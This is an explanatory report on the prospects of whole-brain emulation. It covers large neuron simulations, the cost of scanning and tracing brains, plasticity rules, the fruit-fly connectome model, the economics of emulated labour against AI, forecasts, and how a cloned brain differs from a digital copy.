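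The team tested the model against functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. At rest, the model's signals had a correlation of 0.93 with the person's. But the team had repeatedly adjusted synapse strengths to make the two agree, so this figure measures how well the model fits the recording and is little evidence of what it can predict. A harder test used recordings made while the person rated pictures. The team fitted the model's input to activity in a visual area and let the signals spread from there. The correlation averaged 0.53 across the brain and 0.37 in the regions beneath the cortex.

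Brain scans are also a weak check on a simulation's wiring. The team fitted its model using a network of 200 million neurons, and found that much larger networks built to the same plan produced very similar scan signals. If a network 430 times smaller than the full-sized one produces nearly the same signals, a good match can't show that the full-sized network has the right connections.

A larger run followed in September 2026, when Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report how efficiently the program uses additional processors, but not its speed relative to real time. The program sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' theoretical peak, which shows that peak speed is a poor guide to performance in this kind of work.

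CerebroSim saves memory with a method that an emulation could not use. Because its connections are random, the program can store a short set of instructions for a neuron's synapses and regenerate the same ones each time the neuron fires. In a test on less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method only works if the synapses are random and never change. No short set of instructions would reproduce the wiring a person has acquired over a lifetime, and regenerating a synapse would erase any changes from learning. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they judged that biologists do not yet know enough to set its rules for a whole brain.

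The delay in LineShine's network also suggests a limit on how fast an emulation could run. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop. At a hundred times human speed, the five-compartment model would have to complete each step in one microsecond. That would be hard for an emulation spread over thousands of chips, however fast each chip was.

Another large run may take place on the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had demonstrated this, but the team ran its networks on up to 1,024 graphics chips of another machine. Their model of 32 areas of a macaque's cortex, with about 4 million neurons, ran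 roughly 15 times slower than real time.

A computer can simulate far fewer neurons when each one is more realistic. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, by the Allen Institute writer Dueweke, describes a model of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. The model has almost ten million biophysically realistic neurons and 26 billion synapses, about 1/4,000 as many synapses as CerebroSim. The run used 145,728 nodes, according to Feng and colleagues.

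None of the human-scale models is a copy of anyone's brain, because nobody has a wiring diagram of a whole human brain. A short companion to the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### Scanning and tracing a brain

Every current method of mapping synapses across a brain works only on dead brains. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it up and image the pieces. An electron microscope needs slices tens of nanometres thick. It shows the shape of every cell but almost nothing about which molecules are present, including the receptors that help to determine what a synapse does. In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse the tissue with a gel that swells to about twenty times its width, so that an ordinary light microscope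 can pick out the synapses. They can also attach coloured antibodies to particular proteins. X-rays can image much thicker slices. An Asia-Pacific collaboration plans to X-ray an entire human brain, but at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse for synapses.

The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. It is less than a millionth of a brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Imaging a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce 2 to 2.8 million petabytes, roughly half a million times as much as the finished emulation would need to hold in memory. Compression can shrink such images up to 128-fold.

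The Asimov Press essay cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 240,000 microscope-years and cost $480 billion to $720 billion.

Expansion microscopy is currently slower but has more room to improve. One leading method, LICONN, images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes already record data 56 times faster, but not yet sharply enough to trace neurons. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's sharpness, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing the scan in one year would then take about 16,000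 microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each, plus staff and chemicals.

The next step is to trace each neuron through the images. Software does most of this, but it sometimes joins two cells together or loses a thin fibre. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

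Two developments have made tracing neurons far more practical. The non-profit E11 Bio has created protein "barcodes" that make each neuron light up in its own colour, so that software can match up its broken pieces. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system released in 2025, checks about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. With these tools and expansion microscopy, a full map of a mouse brain would take about five years and $100 million, according to an estimate in the Asimov Press essay. The Wellcome report had put the cost of proofreading by people alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. A human brain would still take 18 billion hours to check at PATHFINDER's rate.

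Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome, in 2025 dollars, to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The companion summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. It uses a budget of $100 billion as the threshold for mapping a human brain, which is $1.16 for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

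### The rules for change

Even a perfect scan would capture the brain at only one moment, so an emulation also needs the rules for how the brain changes from one state to the next. Biologists largely know these rules for the fastest changes. They have tested equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's for decades, and work on mouse cortex has shown that the size of a synapse in an image reliably predicts its strength.

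Slower changes in the brain are much harder to model. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones grow over days and weeks. Under the best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires shortly after. This rule doesn't explain what happens during rapid bursts of spikes. More elaborate rules that track calcium inside the cell do better, but nobody knows how well rules from laboratory experiments describe a brain in everyday life.

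To work out such a rule, a researcher would ideally examine the same synapse in full detail before and after it changed. But imaging methods sharp enough to do this destroy the tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. Scanning another brain doesn't solve the problem, because its synapses have a different history.

One alternative is to grow many neurons of the same type in dishes, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them after a set time and look for changes. The neurons take one to three months to mature, each gives only one result, and they may not behave as they would in a brain. Nobody knows whether a million results would be enough, or even a hundred million. Researchers could also derive the rule by simulating the chemistry inside a synapse, but with today's software each simulated result would cost far more than a real one. If either approach worked, other teams could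 probably reuse much of the answer, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in the rules.

Small errors in the update rules could matter a great deal. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that fast signalling tolerates damage. Learning is more easily disturbed, since a common sedative or a night without sleep can impair the ability to form memories. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore be recognisable as the original person at first but become less like them over time. With no update rules, it might keep the person's old memories but could not form new ones.

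### The fruit fly

The FlyWire project produced a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The work included 33 person-years of proofreading. Biologists can use the diagram to test how much of an animal's behaviour its wiring explains.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the strength of each connection on the number of synapses in the map, and made it excitatory or inhibitory according to the chemical that the sending neuron was predicted to release. They fitted only one number, a scaling factor that applied to every synapse. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

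The team then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to tastes such as sugar and water, or to movement of the antennae, and which neurons the fly needs to feed or groom. They checked these predictions in real flies by recording from neurons, silencing them or switching them on with light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions were correct. Shiu co-authored their report and holds shares in Eon Systems, the company developing the model further.

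This is strong evidence that wiring explains a lot, given that the team fitted a single number. But the tests concentrated on two circuits that biologists already understood well, so the score is little evidence of how well the model works in the rest of the brain. The model's neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas many real neurons fire spontaneously. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between cells and treats dopamine, which alters how whole circuits behave, as a simple excitatory signal.

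In March 2026 Eon Systems connected a version of this model to NeuroMechFly v2, a simulated fly body developed in Switzerland. In the company's video the fly walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism reported that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The article also gives the model's accuracy as 95%, without explaining how it was measured. It attributes that figure to the 2024 research, not to the new simulated body, but Zanichelli and colleagues give 91% for the same research.

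The video is weaker evidence than it appears. FlyWire's map covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs, so something other than mapped wiring had to turn the brain's output into steps. An earlier version of NeuroMechFly had learned to walk like a real fly without a connectome, so a lifelike walk may come more from the body's software than from the copied brain. The feeding movement is better evidence, because the motor neuron that extends the feeding tube is part of the brain model.

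A newer map could close this gap. In 2025 the Janelia research campus in the United States and a group in Cambridge released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It covers about 166,000 neurons, some 33,000 of them in the nerve cord. A model built from it could simulate a signal travelling from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs, using the wiring of a single animal.

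Such a model would still need update rules to learn. Real flies remember being rejected by a mate and the outcomes of past fights. The 2024 model's synapses never change, so it cannot learn, even if given a body. According to the companion summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars each. The summary proposes that such projects establish which biological details an emulation needs before anyone funds a mammal emulation.

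## Whether brain-like hardware makes brain emulation more or less likely

Denser and cheaper chips could make brain emulation more likely by making an emulation cheaper to run (the enabling effect). They could also make it less likely, because the same chips run AI that does the work people wanted emulations for (the substitution effect). Both effects can occur together, since better chips could let more builders afford an emulation while giving fewer of them a reason to build one.

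### The enabling effect

The argument that emulation has become more likely has three premises: emulating a human brain takes a great deal of computing power, computing power is now far cheaper and denser than it was, and a shortage of it is what has held emulation back. Nobody seriously disputes the first two, so the argument depends on the third.

In 2014 it was reasonable to guess that hardware would be the last requirement for brain emulation to be met. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that a human emulation needs enough computing power, a project with the money to buy it, a scanner that can handle a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The program drew random values for each, including a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and repeated this 100,000 times. Hardware arrived last in 56%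 of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But with a different set of historical data on computing costs, hardware came last in only 32% of scenarios and neuroscience in 51%. Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses.

Max Schons now argues in the Asimov Press essay that computer speed no longer limits brain models. The best evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than enough for the worm's 300. Chips have improved for forty years since, and the worm's wiring diagram is available, but nobody has built a convincing simulation of it. Modellers lack the measurements they need to set each neuron's parameters. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of a worm that is held still, and less than a third when it crawls. Recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times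 a second would require 17 trillion measurements per second. Today's best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, which falls short of that rate by a factor of nearly a million.

Hardware could still matter for a human emulation, which is about 300 million times larger than the worm's. Schons estimates that a human brain model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20,000 graphics chips. The more detailed five-compartment model might fit on the same number of H100s if engineers could safely delete many of its weakest synapses. Renting 20,000 H100s at about $2 per chip per hour would cost about $40,000 an hour. A project with $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's budget range, could run one emulation for nearly three years, while a project with $1 million could run it for about 25 hours. So the richest projects can already afford the hardware at this level of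 detail. But computing power would again be an obstacle if a faithful emulation had to track individual molecules, because nobody could afford enough of it.

Extra computing power greatly improved ordinary AI because its developers had the internet to train on. Brain modellers have no equivalent store of data, and faster chips do not create one. They can still help, mostly indirectly, by tracing neurons through images or simulating the chemistry of a synapse. But they help brain emulation much less than one would expect from comparing operations per second.

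### Surplus hardware

Cheap hardware could matter far more once a first emulation works. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines a popular argument that inexpensive brain-level hardware would lead to human-level AI within two decades. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), contrasts two cases. If the software is easy, someone builds human-level AI as soon as the largest computers can run it. Little hardware is then left for more copies, and the supply of new chips limits growth. If the software is hard, chips keep improving while researchers work on it. When they succeed, they can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones. Sandberg called this spare capacity a "hardware overhang" and noted that it applies to emulations too, if neuroscience is what delays them.

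Surplus hardware would not make the first emulation arrive sooner, but it would make its arrival more abrupt. Sandberg's 2014 model measured the surplus as the number of emulations that could be run for $1 million when the first one arrives, since that was roughly the price at which an emulation would begin to compete with a human worker. When hardware arrived last, this number was by definition one or fewer. When scanning or neuroscience arrived last, it could be enormous. A quarter of scenarios reached several billion emulations and a tenth reached 10^16, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such extremes. A breakthrough in neuroscience could also come with little warning, after years in which the field seemed to make no progress.

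In 2026 there would be hardly any surplus. If an H100 costs about $30,000, the chips for one emulation cost $600 million, so $1 million buys a six-hundredth of them. AI 2027 forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if nobody used the chips for anything else.

The longer the delay, the larger the surplus would be. Memory is the main constraint on an emulation, and the memory on NVIDIA's flagship chip has doubled about every 2.2 years since 2022. If that continued and new chips cost no more than old ones, $1 million would buy about two emulations in 2048 and about a thousand in 2068. New chips tend to cost more, so these figures are generous. A sudden population of billions of emulations would require either a very long delay or a brain much simpler than the five-compartment model assumes.

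### The substitution effect and Hanson's economy of emulations

According to the substitution argument, better chips reduce the incentive to emulate anyone if the people who would pay for emulations mainly want human-level work done and if AI can do that work more cheaply on the chips that could run an emulation.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for a very different outcome, in which emulations take over most of the economy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the premise that AI may be one of the hardest design problems people ever face. Computers would then match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small units such as synapses and cells respond to their inputs. They could then scan a brain unit by unit and run the resulting model on a computer. These "uploads" would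 be productive workers, so investors would pay to create them.

Copying would then transform the labour market. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to be copied as long as each copy would find its life worth living. A copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. More copies are worth making as long as lawyers earn more than the minimum this upload would accept, so wages for contract law quickly fall to about that minimum. Many existing lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are now more lawyers than before, because a large share of them are copies of one person. This requires only a few willing uploads, since their copies can fill the market.

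The economic argument is sound if its premise is right, but Hanson explicitly says that uploads would attract big money "without A.I." The same essay compares having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves as skilled as their owner, who would then have hardly any reason to work. An investor with such AIs would have equally little reason to fund uploads.

Hanson developed the scenario in a 2016 book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation), and defended its starting point with a rough survey. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field typically report that it has come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities in that time, without noticeably speeding up. At that rate, going the whole way would take two to four centuries. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that it was too early to put much effort into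 the risks of AI.

Progress since then has been much faster than that extrapolation. Hanson's 1994 essay suggested that the first uploads, with only crude hands and eyes, could earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics. In September 2026 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026), no longer expected ever to prove a theorem that needed a human to prove it. AI has also improved at more ordinary jobs. The newsletter *AI #175* reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable had sharply raised the top score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on the kind of projects companies pay freelancers to do.

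Hanson was still presenting the scenario in *The Age of EM* (2026), a talk recorded in Puerto Rico. One of Hanson's later arguments does not depend on AI being centuries away. New technologies rarely replace old ones completely, and people still walk even though they have cars. Mental work is extremely varied, so AI might take over most of it and still leave many tasks that brains do better. Biological brains lose jobs to AI partly because their hardware is slow. Emulations would run on the same chips as AI, so they might win back some of those jobs. On this view, the scenario would be relevant even if emulations earned only a tenth of the world's income. Hanson once put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at no less than 5%, and later raised it to 80%.

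That argument assumes that AI will remain a set of specialised tools that improve separately, but a single language model can now write code, draft contracts and prove theorems. It also assumes that neither emulations nor AI would have an advantage if both could use the same chips. The price per chip would be the same, but an emulation needs vastly more chips.

### What an hour of emulated work would cost

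Suppose that an emulation occupies N chips, each renting at p dollars an hour, and runs at s times human speed. One hour of its thinking costs Np/s. An employer who only wants the work done will hire it if

Np/s < w  and  Np/s < A,

where w is a human's hourly wage and A is the price of getting the same work from AI.

A real-time emulation running on 20,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a skilled human. Memory determines the number of chips, so their arithmetic circuits have spare capacity, and the emulation might run up to five times faster on the same hardware. If engineers could not delete any synapses, the emulation might need 40,000 chips.

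The cost of the chips would have to halve five to nine times to match the human wage. The table uses two rates, a doubling of memory per chip every 2.2 years and a faster doubling of hardware capacity every 16 months. The faster rate comes from the billionfold growth since 1970 reported in Sandberg's 2010 summary.

| Emulation | Cost per hour of thought | Halvings needed to reach $200 | Years at one per 2.2 years | Years at one per 16 months |
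|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips, five times human speed | $8,000 | 5.3 | 12 | 7 |
| 20,000 chips, human speed | $40,000 | 7.6 | 17 | 10 |
| 40,000 chips, human speed | $80,000 | 8.6 | 19 | 12 |

At the slower rate, a human-speed emulation on 20,000 chips would become cheaper than a skilled worker in about 2043, so chip costs alone would not rule out emulated labour for long.

AI is a much harder competitor, because cheaper chips make it cheaper too. If one copy of a leading model takes 8 to 16 H100s, it costs $16 to $32 an hour, and the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. When the price of a chip halves, both costs halve and the ratio stays the same. In symbols, if the AI uses M chips and does the work of k people, then A is Mp/k, and the price p cancels out of the second condition:

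N/s < M/k.

Even a five-times-faster emulation needs 4,000 chips for each person's worth of work, while the AI needs 16 if it does the work of one person. The gap is wider for work that AI does well, since each copy usually serves many customers at once. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. The same memo would cost $120,000 if an emulated expert spent three hours on it.

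Better AI could make emulations more expensive for a while. If 16 chips can do work worth $200 an hour, each chip earns $12.50 an hour, and no owner will rent it out for $2. At $12.50 per chip, the emulation costs $250,000 an hour. The price would fall again only as factories made more chips or competition reduced the value of AI work.

Emulations could still compete in two ways. First, some jobs may remain beyond AI, so that k is close to zero. An emulation would then only have to be cheaper than a human. But these would have to be jobs that a mind without a human body can do and that AI still can't do in the 2040s, and the number of such jobs is shrinking.

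The second is compression, in which a developer trains a smaller network to imitate the emulation. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 is already fast enough to do what the brain does, so the smaller network might run for a few dollars an hour. Imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour might be fairly easy. Imitating how that person's beliefs and memories would develop over years is much harder, and might require running the full emulation for years to produce the training data. The smaller network may also only simulate the person rather than emulate them. Buyers who only wanted good work would have no reason to require that their network be modelled on a human.

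### Motives that cheap AI does not remove

The substitution argument applies only to people who want work done, and medical researchers want a brain to study. The Allen Institute says a digital brain might help explain conditions such as ALS (a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement), addiction and psychiatric disorders, and hopes researchers could use one to screen drugs for safety. AI can suggest drugs, but somebody still has to test them on a brain. Researchers could also use a slow emulation, and they don't need it to be a particular person. Their alternatives are animals, patients and dishes of cells, so an emulation has to beat those on cost and accuracy. At $40,000 an hour, a 1,000-hour experiment would cost $40 million, which would limit early use to a few important questions.

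Neuroscientists have a related motive. Schons sees emulations as tools for finding out how evolution solved computational problems, and hopes they could help connect the firing of neurons with personality and consciousness. In a model, researchers could change one synapse and run the same minute again, which nobody can do with a living brain. Cheap AI may strengthen this motive by making the results easier to analyse.

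AI competes least with brain emulation when the motive is personal survival, because someone who wants to go on living as an emulation will not accept a more capable AI as a substitute. Hanson expected some people to agree to the procedure even if it destroyed their original brain, and pointed out that stored back-ups would give near-immortality to those who could afford it. At present prices, running one emulation continuously would cost $350 million a year. Sixteen halvings would reduce that to about $5,000, which would take 35 years at the slower rate. Accuracy is a larger obstacle than cost. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to combine data from many individuals. Copying one person's memories and character is a further step, and nobody can say how long it would take.

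Some people want emulations because they trust human values more than an artificial system's. They have proposed copying trustworthy people to supervise AI during a dangerous period, gradually enhancing an emulated person into a superintelligence, or studying an emulation as a working example of human values. Sandberg thought in 2010 that emulations had this advantage over AI, and suggested that developing them early might be safer than waiting for a sudden breakthrough in AI.

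The case for using emulated people to supervise AI is weaker now. They would probably arrive after the AI they were meant to supervise, and one hour of emulation would cost as much as hiring 200 skilled people for an hour. Fidelity matters even more here than in medicine, since an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might have permanently impaired judgement. Even a perfect copy would live in circumstances no human has ever faced, and trustworthy people do not always stay trustworthy when they gain power. Emulated supervisors would be most useful if governments agreed to halt AI development and kept to the agreement long enough for someone to build an emulation. A lasting halt would also suspend the substitution effect, since it would keep better AI from competing with emulations.

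### How AI and emulation research affect each other

AI reduces the commercial demand for emulations but makes them easier to build. Google's PATHFINDER cuts the human labour of checking traced neurons about 80-fold. It learned from thousands of verified neurons what their branches normally look like, so it can reject an implausible join without human review. Schons expects software to take over nearly all of this checking within a few years.

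Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole project to the same extent. Emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and chemistry limits the speed of laboratory work. New observations could also add work, for example if they show that an accurate model needs hundreds of molecular labels per neuron rather than a few.

Research may also help AI more than it helps emulation. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI argue that researchers must learn to emulate parts of a brain before they can emulate a whole one. Suppose that a team discovers how neurons adjust their connections so efficiently, but still lacks a complete scan or an accurate model of the brain's hormones. The team can't copy a person, but an AI company can immediately build the learning rule into its next system. Partial results would therefore tend to produce more powerful AI long before they produced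 an emulation. Researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in the model with machine learning, which would make this worse because a trained substitute may perform well without working as a human brain does. On this argument, emulation research increases the risk from AI at every stage before a whole-brain emulation is achieved.

One reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. Engineers developed the designs and training methods behind modern language models with almost no help from brain research, although the idea of an artificial neuron came from biology and studies of vision influenced the image-recognition networks of the 1980s. Supporters of the argument answer that neuroscientists don't yet understand enough of the brain for anyone to borrow much from it. That is plausible, but the danger then depends on a discovery that may never come, or that may come after AI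 developers have stopped needing it.

A second reply is that mapping a brain is different from understanding it. A wiring diagram does not contain the update rules, so connectome projects may carry less of this risk than work on update rules, though a good map would help other researchers test ideas about learning. People also disagree about whether the transfer is bad. The Allen Institute counts better and more energy-efficient AI among the benefits it hopes for from emulation research. If the research did produce such AI, it would strengthen the substitution effect by giving emulations an even stronger competitor.

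### Forecasts

The available forecasts put AI that can do most office work ahead of human emulation.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064, 75% by 2080 |
| Asimov Press | 2026 | First human emulation, not of a particular person | Late 2040s, but possibly 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute | May 2026 | Human emulation | A few decades away |
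| *My AI Opinions* | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

The last row comes from *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It is one writer's judgement, based partly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can finish. The emulation dates are no more certain. Schons calls the late 2040s optimistic and makes that date conditional on someone first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly. Schons expects that step within three to eight years. A mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one would cost tens of billions. But a simple extrapolation in Schons's essay puts the cost of the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion, so the forecast depends on costs falling much further.

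The forecasts also depend on each other. Neither Sandberg's model nor Schons's estimate assumes that AI will take over most scientific work before the first human emulation. If *My AI Opinions* is right about 2034, emulation could arrive sooner than Schons expects, because AI would design the experiments and trace the neurons. Emulation would still take at least a year, and probably several, because experiments on update rules would have to wait for cultured neurons to mature, and a careful team would scan and emulate several mice before destroying a human brain to copy it.

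## Growing a cloned brain and copying a brain digitally

A biological clone starts with a person's genes and grows a brain of its own, while an emulation copies the brain the person already has. Because the word "clone" suggests an exact copy, a brain grown from someone's DNA might be mistaken for an emulation made of living cells.

To clone an adult animal, scientists take the nucleus of a body cell, which holds nearly all of the cell's DNA, and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. If the egg develops into an embryo, a female carries it to term. Scientists produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. Nobody has successfully cloned a human, according to Lin's *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (2026). Even a successful clone would usually lack a little of the donor's DNA, because mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have their own small genome and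 come with the egg.

### How much information each process copies

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and takes 2 bits to record, so *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) puts the total at 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. People inherit two sets, one from each parent, but these are so similar that the second adds little information. *Lost in translation* compares the total to the contents of an old compact disc and calls it implausible that every base pair matters to the brain.

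The storage needed to record a brain's wiring depends on how much detail the record includes. The lowest estimate in *Lost in translation* is one bit for each of 10^14 synapses. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) uses 4.7 bits per synapse and 7,000 synapses per neuron. Neither figure includes the data needed to record which neurons each synapse joins. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list that gives each synapse's receiving neuron and a 5-bit strength needs 42 bits per entry. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the storage for a full geometric model. Its highest figure is 6.4 petabytes, for a cortex that has lost a quarter of its synapses to disease, so a healthy cortex would need about 8.6 petabytes.

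| What the record contains | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | 0.75 gigabytes | 1 |
| One bit for each of 100 trillion synapses | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |
| Strengths of 600 trillion synapses | 350 terabytes | 470,000 |
| Receiving neuron and strength for 170 trillion synapses | 0.9 petabytes | 1.2 million |
| Memory for the five-compartment emulation | 3 to 5 petabytes | 4 to 7 million |
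| Full geometry, at the highest synapse count | 8.6 petabytes | 11 million |

A working emulation therefore takes petabytes, though a bare list of connections would fit into slightly less than one.

One objection to comparing the two sizes this way comes from *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"*, which argues that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produced it. If about a gigabyte of genes can build a brain, most of the petabytes must be redundant, and a short set of growth rules could replace them.

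A genome compresses only part of the information in an adult brain's wiring. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes the genome of a large-brained animal as a set of rules for wiring, since it has no room for a list of connections. Chance events during growth also affect the wiring, as does everything the person later sees, hears and does, and the genome can't compress these effects. A clone would get the same rules, but its own chance events and experiences would wire its brain differently.

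### Why the same genes produce different brains

The best evidence comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Its nervous system has only roughly 7,000 synapses, and a list of where they lead would take about 8 kilobytes. Zador gives the worm as an example of an animal whose genome could specify every connection, so if genes fixed the wiring of any animal, they should fix the worm's.

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, tested this by mapping the brains of eight genetically identical worms, raised in the same conditions, at ages from hatching to adulthood. They counted two cells as connected if at least one synapse joined them. They separated the connections that changed consistently with age from those that differed between worms. About 43% of connections varied from one worm to another. These were mostly weak, averaging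 1.4 synapses each in adults, compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they contained only 16% of all synapses. The overall shape of the brain and the positions of its nerve fibres hardly varied.

So genes determine a worm's general brain layout and its strongest connections but leave many of the weak ones undetermined. The study did not test whether the differences changed how the worms behaved. Only two of the eight worms were adults, so the exact percentage is less certain than the fact that the connections vary.

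In fruit flies, wiring differences that aren't inherited cause at least some of the variation in how directly individuals walk towards an object. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, studied a group of visual neurons whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain, by an amount that varies from fly to fly. They let flies walk back and forth between two dark stripes and found that those with more lopsided wiring took straighter paths. Silencing these neurons removed the relationship, and making the wiring more lopsided made the flies walk straighter.

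For humans the evidence is indirect. Identical twins have the same nuclear genes, yet even twins who grow up together differ. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different* suggests that chance in brain development may be one reason, since humans use the same cellular mechanisms as flies. Nobody has compared twins' brains synapse by synapse. A clone would probably differ from its donor more than one twin differs from the other, since it would develop in a different womb and grow up decades later.

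### A clone and an emulation compared

A clone has a human body and goes through a human childhood, whereas an emulation is software, so whoever controls the computer can copy, change or delete it like any other file.

| | Biological clone | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to maturity | Nine months in the womb and about 20 years | Adult from the first moment, once the scan and model are finished |
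| Body and upbringing | Needs both | Keeps the effects of the original's upbringing, but needs some substitute for the body's signals |
| More copies | Each needs a pregnancy and a childhood | Each needs a copy of the file, and its own chips while it runs |
| Pausing | Only as a frozen embryo, before it has a brain | At any step, by saving the state |
| Speed | Fixed by biology | Set by the hardware, up to a limit |
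| Editing | Genes before birth, and afterwards only what is possible with anyone | Any stored value, though nobody yet knows which values to change |
| Deletion | Death | Erasing every saved copy |

Someone who wants work done will care most about time to maturity and speed. In Hanson's scenario, an investor copies a contract lawyer and immediately has a second one. Cloning the lawyer would produce a baby, who might have some of the same aptitudes but would know no law and might prefer a different job. Faster chips would not shorten the clone's childhood. At the slower rate of hardware progress used earlier, an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour when the clone was born would cost about $75 an hour by the clone's twentieth birthday. The clone would then be one more worker, free to take a job elsewhere. Cloning therefore has no enabling effect, and it offers an employer little more than hiring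 does.

Someone who wants to survive has even less reason to choose a clone. Like an identical twin, a clone would have none of the donor's memories, so the donor would not live on in it. Parents who want a genetically related child might still want a clone, but that has nothing to do with computing.

The ethical differences come mainly from memory and control. A cloned child would matter morally as much as any other child, since identical twins show that sharing a genome makes no difference to moral status. Whether an emulation matters in the same way is disputed. If it does, whoever runs it has powers that no parent has over a child. They could pause it without its knowledge, or restore yesterday's saved state so that it forgot what they had done to it today. Stealing an emulation would also be far more serious than stealing a DNA sample, which may reveal someone's ancestry and disease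 risks. The emulation may contain everything the person remembers, and the thief could run it and ask it questions.

Easy copying appeals to employers, but it also lets one mistreated file become a thousand mistreated emulations.

### Hard cases

An organoid is a small ball of tissue, grown from stem cells, that develops some of the features of an organ. A laboratory can take skin cells from a living person, turn them into stem cells and grow a brain organoid with that person's genes. Tangermann (2026), in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*, reports that scientists kept such organoids growing for five years to study how they age. A brain organoid is a biological clone in that it has the donor's genome, but it is not a copy of the donor because it contains none of the donor's learned wiring. If someone trained it through electrodes, whatever it learned would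 be new.

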